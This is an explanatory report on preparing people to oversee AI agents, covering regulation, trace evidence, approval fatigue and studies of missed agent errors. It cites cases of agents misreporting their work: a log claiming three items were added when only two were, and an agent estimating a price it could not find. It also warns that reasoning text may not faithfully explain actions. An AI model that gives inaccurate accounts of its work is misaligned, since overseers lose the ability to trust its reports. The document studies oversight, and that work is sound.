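# Training human overseers of AI agents: domain expertise, common agent errors and the limits of chain-of-thought explanations

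## What a human overseer of an AI agent decides, and from what evidence

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and carry out actions through tools, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot can draft a letter for its user to send, while an agent can also send the letter, log it in a customer database and book the follow-up call. Organisations that use agents often appoint an overseer, a person with the authority to approve, change, stop or audit what the agent does. Overseers learn most of what they know about the work from a written record, and the agent wrote much of that record itself, so the job takes more preparation than its description suggests.

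There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as systems that usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides the steps for itself. Overseers have to know both, because the action-space limits the damage a bad approval can do and autonomy determines how many of the agent's own choices led to each request.

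In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as the deliberate monitoring of a system combined with intervention in it. "Deliberate" means that organisations must assign people to the role and train them for it. An overseer also needs enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to do so. They warn that making people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control.

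### Three points at which a person can judge an agent

An agent that pays a company's suppliers might read each invoice, match it to a purchase order, check the bank details and send the money.

The overseer can review the plan before the agent acts, to judge whether the agent has understood the request and whether its steps would fulfil it. IMDA describes plans that cannot achieve the task, contradict what the user meant or drift from an earlier plan. It suggests that editing the plan before the agent proceeds may work better than simply approving or rejecting it. In the payments case, the overseer might add a step to telephone the supplier whenever the bank details have changed. But a plan shows what the agent intends to do and few results, so even a sensible plan can fail when the agent carries it out.

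The overseer can also approve a single action, with the agent pausing just before it acts to wait for the decision. IMDA recommends such checkpoints for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as payments and permanent deletions, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification with the decision.

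However, one approval may cover later actions as well as the one on the screen. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent used by engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lapses at the end of the session. Approval for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for a project or a command. A developer who once approved a command for fetching documentation might later face one that begins the same way and then writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can prompt for fresh approval in that case, which is a sensible protection but depends on the software detecting the difference.

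The third point of review is an audit of a finished run. It comes too late to prevent errors in that run, but some errors become visible only then. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and ended the month at a loss. An overseer asked to approve one discount without seeing the cost price would have little reason to refuse, but a month of sales figures would give them one.

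Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, and systemic oversight, in which people study results in aggregate and then retrain or redesign the system. Much of the evidence for systemic oversight comes from audits. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to observing and auditing afterwards, and acknowledges that continuous oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. An organisation therefore has to choose what its overseers focus on.

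### What a trace contains, and who produced it

At all three points the overseer works from a trace, which records the agent's plan, tool calls, results, reasoning text and final report. At the plan stage the trace may not contain much yet. How far the overseer can rely on each part depends on where it came from.

The request comes from the user, and the standing instructions come from whoever configured the agent. Both are usually outside the trace, but an overseer cannot judge an action without them, because an agent can flawlessly make a payment that nobody asked for.

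The agent writes both the plan and the tool calls. A tool call is the actual instruction sent to other software, such as an instruction to pay a specific amount to a specific account. Where logging software captures the call as the agent makes it, the overseer has a record of what the agent tried to do rather than an account of it.

A tool result, such as a bank's confirmation, database rows or an error message, comes from the environment. Because the agent did not write it, it is usually the best evidence in the trace, but an overseer should still question it. The agent chose the query, so a true result may answer the wrong question. For example, a database may return last year's bank details because the agent never searched the newer table. Outsiders may also have written the content, so a tool can accurately return a fraudulent invoice. IMDA also points out that developers can set up one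 agent to call another as a tool. In that case, the logged tool result is text written by another model.

Another source of evidence is the chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers or acts. Many products show a reasoning summary instead, which is a shortened or rewritten version of that text. Both can help an overseer see where to look, but neither is a reliable account of what produced the action.

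The agent also writes the final report, so a statement such as "All 37 invoices paid, no discrepancies" is a claim that the overseer can check against the tool calls and their results. If the bank's records show 36 payments, the overseer relies on those records rather than the report.

Approval requests can contain text of the same sort. In one of IMDA's examples, CodeBuddy proposes a command that backs up a database and explains in plain language that it will compress the copy, save it to a named folder and leave the original unmodified, so the operation is read-only. This is accurate about the database, but the command also leaves a complete, unencrypted copy of the data in that folder. Someone who can read the command will want to know who else has access to the folder. IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and to spare people long logs and raw data. That is reasonable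 for anyone who handles dozens of requests a day, but a short request replaces the record with a description, so the overseer also needs easy access to the raw call and the ability to read it.

### The four outcomes of a decision

The agent's action is right or wrong, and the overseer lets it through or does not.

| | Overseer approves | Overseer rejects or changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's action is right** | Correct approval | False alarm |
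| **Agent's action is wrong** | Miss | Hit |

The hit rate is the share of wrong actions that the overseer rejects or corrects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct actions that the overseer rejects or changes. Both are necessary because overall accuracy can be very misleading when the agent is usually right. Suppose the payments agent proposes 1,000 payments and 20 are wrong. An overseer who approves everything decides correctly 98 per cent of the time but catches none of the errors. A second overseer stops 15 of the 20 wrong payments but also holds up 49 good ones, for a hit rate of 75 per cent, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and an overall accuracy of 94.6 per cent. If a misdirected payment costs far more than a delayed one, the company is much better off with the second overseer.

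False alarms waste time and can lead an overseer to replace a correct action with a wrong one. Gaube and colleagues count this among the risks of oversight itself. Their most demanding standard is appropriate reliance, which means intervening on errors and accepting good output well enough that the person and system together outperform either one alone.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines it similarly. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the definition as the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Automation bias causes overseers to miss errors, but they may also miss an error because the trace lacks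 the fact that would have exposed it, or because they checked carefully but didn't know enough. For example, a warning about automation bias doesn't help an overseer who examined a tax code closely but didn't know it was obsolete.

### Who asks for trained overseers

IMDA addresses the matter most directly. Section 2.2.2 of its framework (version 1.5, published in May 2026 and updated in June) covers human oversight, and three needs stand out.

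Overseers should learn to identify common failure modes, which are recurring types of agent error with a recognisable cause. IMDA's examples are inconsistent reasoning and reliance on outdated policies. A case elsewhere in the framework illustrates the second. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent to answer security questionnaires and found early on that it gave inaccurate answers when the knowledge base held several versions of a document, some of them expired.

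IMDA also cautions that chain-of-thought reasoning is not analogous to human reasoning and may not faithfully explain the agent's actions. It wants organisations to ensure that overseers have the domain expertise to evaluate those actions, meaning knowledge of the work itself rather than of AI. It gives the example of people who "vibe code" (have an agent write software from plain-language requests), who may lack the engineering background to tell whether the code is robust. IMDA also recommends regular audits of the overseers, using indicators such as override rates and response times.

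The EU AI Act is binding law. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems in certain regulated products or intended for use in the areas listed in Annex III. An agent that screens job applicants would ordinarily be high-risk, while one that pays invoices probably would not.

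Three provisions bear on overseers. "Provider" here means the company that supplies the system, and "deployer" the organisation that uses it.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems generally | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate the system for them | Now |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, override and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
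| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The new dates and the new wording of Article 4 come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 4 used to oblige providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, and an added sentence clarifies that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The legislators' stated reason was that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

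The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26(2) without changing their text. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until 2 December 2027, the only one of these three duties that applies is the one the Omnibus has just softened.

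Even once the stricter duties apply, it is doubtful that they will suit agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 presupposes behaviour that people can follow in real time and actions that they can halt or reverse. A payment that has left the account, for example, has no "safe state" to return to. They also read Article 26(2) as the only explicit oversight duty on deployers, and think deployers need not implement the oversight measures that providers design. The text can be read more strictly, because Article 13 requires providers to include those measures in the instructions for use and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues reply, in effect, that this duty is too general to clearly cover complex oversight mechanisms.

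The two approaches overlap only partly on what overseers must know. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a system's "capacities and limitations", which is close to IMDA's point about failure modes. "Competence" in Article 26(2) could well include domain expertise, but the article does not define the word. Article 14 also calls for overseers to interpret output with the tools available, but it contains nothing like IMDA's caution about reasoning text.

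Neither the Singapore framework nor the Act explains how to teach any of this. IMDA recommends training in failure modes and gives two examples, but it provides no exercises and no standard for deciding when someone is ready. The closest its framework comes to a syllabus is a case study of X0PA, a recruitment software company that trains users to expect agents to misinterpret unusual career paths, give less confident evaluations of candidates with little data, and miss a person's communication style in interviews. The case study doesn't describe how X0PA teaches this or whether its users then catch more mistakes. In the EU, the instructions for use will give trainers some material, since providers must disclose accuracy levels and known circumstances that affect them. The European Commission must also publish practical examples of complying with Article 4, but those concern AI literacy for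 staff in general, and overseers who read traces and approve payments need something more specific.

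## Where human review of agent work breaks down

To deal with an agent's error, an overseer has to decide to look, look in the right place, understand the evidence and correct the error. Course planners need to know which of these steps overseers struggle with, so that they don't waste training time on the others. A count of missed errors doesn't show which step failed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps separately by recording what people did while they checked a coding agent's work.

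### Following 71 hidden errors

The participants were 36 people aged 19 to 35 with at least basic Python programming skills. Each completed six short tasks, such as totalling a member's charges or merging overlapping class times. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read the code, run it on examples of their own, edit it or question the agent. The code had to pass hidden automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

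The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't reveal. Each of the two rounds had one task of each kind, and the order varied between participants.

In the billing task, the code was supposed to add up approved charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version silently ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, and neither would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero.

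One participant left no record of the last silent-defect task, so there were 71 cases to follow.

| Stage reached | Cases | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 92% |
| A check aimed at a risk in the task's requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Defect fixed by this route | 26 | 37% |
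| Defect fixed by any route | 28 | 39% |

Participants relied on the compulsory check alone in only six cases. The most common problem was that their extra checks weren't relevant to the defect. In 23 cases they made only generic checks, either rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five they tested a plausible but unrelated risk. In another five they produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

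Participants fixed two more defects by other means. The paper's text attributes both fixes to reading and editing the code by hand, but one caption attributes one of them to a generic check.

In interviews afterwards, one participant described running the test cases and the compulsory check, then assuming the solution was correct because both passed. Another described noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike, and writing a test for this, which failed.

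The boundaries between stages are approximate. The first author sorted participants' messages and test code by hand, and a second author, who independently sorted about a quarter of the material, agreed 75 per cent of the time. Even if several cases belong one row higher or lower, the main loss still occurs when participants choose what to check.

### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed or failed to fix a silent defect. Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 for these failures and 4.30 for successes, a gap too small to help a manager who asks overseers how sure they are.

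Time spent on the task was a better indicator of whether participants dealt with the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they did and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent reviewing it. They also went without typing for about 62 per cent of the time in the successful cases, against about 43 per cent in the others. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they may have been reading or thinking. If so, an organisation that judges its overseers by visible activity could reward the wrong people. Eye movements and heart rate, which the researchers recorded with smart glasses and a watch, did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

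Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People who always claimed to be thorough weren't necessarily more careful than anyone else.

Participants who knew more about programming also resolved more of the silent defects. Those who rated themselves beginners in Python resolved 16.7 per cent, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the trend is what one would expect if overseers need to know the work itself. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at catching the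 agent's errors. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

### Why the second round went better

After the first round, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They then resolved 18 of 35 silent defects (51.4 per cent), up from 10 of 36 (27.8 per cent). That is a large improvement for such a brief intervention, though the feedback may not be the cause.

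Participants did about as much checking in both rounds, going beyond the compulsory check in about nine cases out of ten. They made relevant checks in 50 per cent of cases in the first round and 63 per cent in the second, and recognised the defect in 31 and then 54 per cent. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement only in recognising and resolving defects. Participants produced revealing evidence in 15 cases in the first round and understood it in 11. In the second round they produced it in 20 and understood it in 19, so part of the gain came from interpreting evidence better.

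Every participant received the feedback after three tasks of practice with the agent and the software, so the experiment cannot establish whether the feedback or the practice caused the gain. It had no comparison group that practised without seeing any results, which would have helped to separate the two. One participant said that an unexpected failure made them suspect "a trap" and check more thoroughly. This is some evidence that the feedback helped, but it also suggests that some of the effect was suspicion of the experiment, which may not carry over to an office where agents make far fewer errors. Participants' average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely fell, from 4.17 to 4.09.

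Differences between tasks also make the result harder to interpret. Participants resolved the billing defect in nine of 12 cases but the defect in the class-times task in only one of 12. The result can't be explained by one set of tasks being easier, because participants resolved 14 defects in each set and the researchers varied which set came first. But within a set, it still mattered a great deal which task contained the silent defect, and a statistical adjustment based on about a dozen cases per task is rough. Dissanayake and colleagues say that learning, the tasks and their position in the session are all possible explanations. The result is encouraging for anyone designing exercises around these stages, but it doesn't show which element to copy.

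Overall, seeing a visible failure did not make participants better at catching silent defects. They caught 39 per cent of those that came before a visible failure in the same round and 40 per cent of those that came after one. Timing may matter, though. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved one of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is only a hint. If it holds up, a single correct result is enough to make people less alert again, so a visible failure by an agent that is usually right would rarely keep them alert for long.

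### Long traces and reasonable-looking steps

A programmer can check code by running it, but much of what agents do can't be tested this way, so the overseer has to judge it from the trace. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research that displays its plan, a description of each action, screenshots and summaries. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

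In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, as people who delegate work to agents often want to do. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common problem, in six of them, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the browser showed only two.

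These scores reflect the agent's ability as well as the participants' oversight, since even an alert participant couldn't always get the agent to do the task properly. The participants' comments are more specific to oversight. They found the text repetitive and had trouble following it again after turning to something else. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust the agent anyway.

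The second study removed the multitasking. Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct, using one of three summaries. These were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each summary was tested on different tasks, with only two wrong answers, so these differences could easily be due more to the tasks than to the summary designs.

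Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more useful. Six of the 12 said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent may go to the right website, open the right page and take the wrong number from it, and every step would still look sensible in a flowchart. Other participants were reassured simply because there was supporting evidence, or didn't open all the screenshots.

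An agent can also reach an acceptable answer by a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a case from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used data from only one fly. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the researchers initially counted the run as a success. An overseer who checks only the answer will miss this kind of error, and checking only the plan will miss a wrong price returned by a sensible search.

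### A better display that didn't catch more errors

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the participant to the relevant place in the trace, with the important text and images highlighted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

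When participants correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Accuracy over all the answers rose from 73 to 77 per cent, which the researchers do not regard as a meaningful difference. The published percentages and average ratings imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose only because participants raised two false alarms with the old display and none with the new one.

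When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display than with the ordinary one, averaging 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The green ticks on the checklist may explain this. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement received a tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it hadn't.

These estimates are imprecise because the study had so few participants. The likely range for the time saved includes no saving, and the range for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. Several admitted that they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. The difference between the displays might therefore be larger at work, and could favour either one. The study does show that participants can like a display,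 work faster with it and feel surer of their answers without catching more errors.

### What developers do on the job

Participants in an experiment know that someone will look at their answers. To study oversight in ordinary work, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve used agents daily, and twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

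The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started, setting limits on what it could do, working out a plan with it and breaking large jobs into small ones that were easier to test. Once the agent was running, they rarely watched it, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agent finished quickly. Developers sometimes reacted to indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

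The developers did most of their checking afterwards, and it was hard because there was a lot of code, which they had not written and understood only superficially. If they found a mistake and asked the agent to correct it, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line, since colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others were happy to let the agent work freely on a prototype that nobody would put to real use.

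To get through the volume, developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's work by its plan, on the assumption that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, not laziness, since nobody can examine everything an agent produces. That view is fair to developers who rely on tests, for instance. Tests provide evidence with little effort, but several developers pointed out that the approach is only as good as the tests themselves. Silent defects can also get past reviewers who rely on them.

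Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is harder to defend, because overseers then check less where they are least able to notice an error. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer took the time to review every line, and the lines "looked legit", but the review gave little protection because the developer didn't know the language. Another developer ran the same request through two agents and felt safer if they agreed, which helps only if the two agents don't make the same mistakes.

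In interviews, people report only what they remember and are willing to admit, and these developers were enthusiasts at well-funded companies who gave their agents small tasks. The amount of material to review grows quickly when several agents work together. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a single question about which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. Anyone auditing the answer would have had to read a 7,230-word log.

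### Approval requests and approval fatigue

Approval requests present the opposite problem, because each may contain only one short command but the next arrives a minute later. People stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In March 2026, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, were accepting 93 per cent of requests.

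Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reported that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because an attentive overseer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if that share were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they are willing to refuse. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, which is less likely to be the reason for rejecting a single command.

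An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives a better indication, because the right answer was known. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated filter blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

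Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing individual approvals with the filter, which became the default for many customers in mid-August. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to insert the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Working developers may well catch more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but even at three times that rate they would approve most of them.

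Many users let agents run commands without asking, and an overseer's skill is no help with requests that never appear. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written standing rules that allow shell commands, and most of these rules are broad enough to let almost anything through. These are the same kind of lasting approvals that IMDA describes at Tencent, but on a large scale.

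More experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to another Anthropic study summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. That may be a sensible use of limited attention, but people interrupt when something looks unusual, so they can miss the many errors that look normal.

Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers). If filters take over routine approvals, overseers will make fewer decisions, and a larger share of them will be difficult.

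### Which failures training can address

The cases that Dissanayake and colleagues followed give a rough upper limit on how much a reviewer's knowledge could help in a setting like theirs. Of the 43 failures, 33 involved a check that was too generic, a check for the wrong risk or a misreading of good evidence. A reviewer who knows how agents tend to go wrong, and what a correct result looks like in the work at hand, is more likely to avoid each of these mistakes. The four unsuccessful repairs were also a matter of skill.

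Not all of those 33 cases were due to ignorance, though. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth more effort. Others may have known how to write a better test and not bothered. Warning people isn't enough either. Every participant received instructions saying that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, yet some still treated a pass as proof that the work was correct. A course would have to give overseers practice in working out what a passed check leaves untested.

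Training helps much less when overseers have too much to review and too little time. An overseer who receives 200 approval requests a day and needs 30 seconds to consider each one properly will spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on them, on top of their other work. Unless the organisation allows for that time or reduces the number of requests, even an expert will start approving them without proper consideration. The 7,230-word log and code that has to be reviewed again after every correction create the same problem. The remedies are smaller tasks, automatic blocking of obviously dangerous actions, and fewer but more important decisions for the overseer.

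Overseers also have little control over the display. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Overseers can learn to ask what an agent has assumed, but finding the answer in a long trace takes longer than reading a list of assumptions. Similarly, warning overseers about green ticks is a poor substitute for showing ticks only beside requirements that someone has independently checked.

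Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, domain expertise and authority to act on what they find. Even a well-trained overseer who sees a problem will not prevent many errors if they cannot stop the agent or get into trouble for delaying the work.

Overseers can miss an error because of their workload or the way the trace is displayed, or because they lack knowledge, so an organisation should find out which before it pays for a course. One inexpensive way is to give the same overseers cases similar to the ones they missed, with ample time and only the relevant part of the trace. If they now find the error, the workload or the display needs to change. If they still approve the action, they lack knowledge that training might supply.

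## The domain expertise an overseer needs

An overseer who misses errors even with ample time and a short trace probably lacks domain expertise, such as an accountant's knowledge of invoices or a database administrator's knowledge of backups.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an incorrect assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's answer is wrong. In this example, the function takes a list of numbers and reports whether any two of them are closer together than a given threshold. The model's assertion looks for two close numbers with different values, when it should look for two close numbers at different positions in the list. It therefore misses a list that contains 3 twice, even though the two 3s are zero apart.

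A programmer who reads this assertion without looking for a particular problem may well find it sensible, but one who knows that repeated values often cause trouble in code like this will doubt its handling of them first. The programmer can test this by running the function on a list of two 3s. The function gives the correct answer, yes, but the assertion raises an error. The programmer then has to recognise that the assertion is wrong, because anyone who trusted it would "repair" a function that already worked.

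Domain expertise helps an overseer pick the requirement most likely to be broken, choose a test that would reveal the violation, and interpret the result. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most of the silent defects at these steps, and those more proficient in Python missed fewer.

### Experience with AI is a different kind of knowledge

Organisations may want to appoint the people who know most about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how a background in AI affects people's reliance on it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After most answers, participants received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn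 scored each person's AI background from how much they had heard about AI, whether they had used it or written programs, and their answers to two factual questions.

People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The estimate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that further knowledge corrects this.

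The result is weaker guidance for choosing overseers than it first appears. The percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. Very few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions correctly.

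*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study of bad AI advice, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the same task. When the AI was wrong about a picture that participants could check for themselves, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent.

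The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. Neither advantage explains the difference between the groups, because neither significantly predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers had accounted for group membership. Military training may have helped, or the cadets may have taken the task more seriously. The cadets were no more willing than the civilians to accept correct advice, and both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice.

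Knowledge of AI still helps. Someone who knows that language models invent references will check that a cited court case exists, but it takes a lawyer to notice that a real case has since been overruled.

### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

Kaufman and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge assertions like the one about close numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, had written the assertions. Each programmer saw ten short functions and had to assume the functions were correct. About half the assertions were wrong.

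The programmers accepted 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but an overseer with the same results would miss about half the errors and raise false alarms on 26 per cent of the correct assertions. The most extreme case was a function that lists the items two lists have in common, where 92 per cent of the programmers accepted the correct assertion but only 10 per cent rejected the incorrect one. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

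Kaufman and colleagues found no overall benefit from plain-language explanations, even accurate ones, although they had predicted that the explanations would help. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, participants were significantly less accurate than with a complete explanation, and more confident than with no explanation.

They also found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or practice in writing assertions improved accuracy. The advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did do better, but there were only seven of them. Experience may not have helped here because the functions were short and came with a description of what they should do, so an experienced programmer had little extra knowledge to apply. Even so, an employer shouldn't take ten years of Python experience as proof that somebody will catch an agent's mistakes.

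The way people checked may matter more. In a follow-up, ten programmers talked through a total of 50 judgements. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that would break it. Seven of their 11 mistakes came from the 12 judgements in which they relied at least partly on intuition. The sample is small, but the results suggest that even an experienced overseer should look for a counterexample before approving code that seems right.

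Specialist knowledge is especially important in security, because insecure code often works normally for an honest user. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a benchmark of generated back ends (the server side of web applications) in which about half of the programs that worked correctly were still open to attack. It also cites an experiment in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

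*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI coding assistant. In one, the assistant wrote code that let users update their profiles. The code took the user's identity from the submitted request instead of the login session, so anyone who altered the request could change someone else's profile. The developer noticed this immediately. A test in which users edit their own profiles would have passed, so finding the flaw depended on knowing that a program must never trust a user's unverified claim about who they are.

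Another developer asked the assistant whether there were any other security concerns, and it said attackers could overwhelm the server with traffic. The developer admitted they hadn't thought of that. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

Asking a model to review code for security takes little expertise, so overseers can apparently hand it part of the review. *Broken by Default* (2026) partly supports this. It took 89 pieces of generated code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security. The models flagged 70 and missed 19. Because every piece was vulnerable, the experiment could not measure false alarms. An overseer who receives a list of warnings also still has to know which ones matter.

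### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

An overseer can run code, but a plan describes work that hasn't happened yet. They have to imagine carrying it out, which is hard for someone who has never done the job. Suppose an agent at a small company proposes to tidy up the customer database:

1. Back up the database.
2. Delete customers who appear twice, keeping the newer record.
3. Move the deleted customers' orders to the records that remain.
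4. Email the sales team to say that the job is finished.

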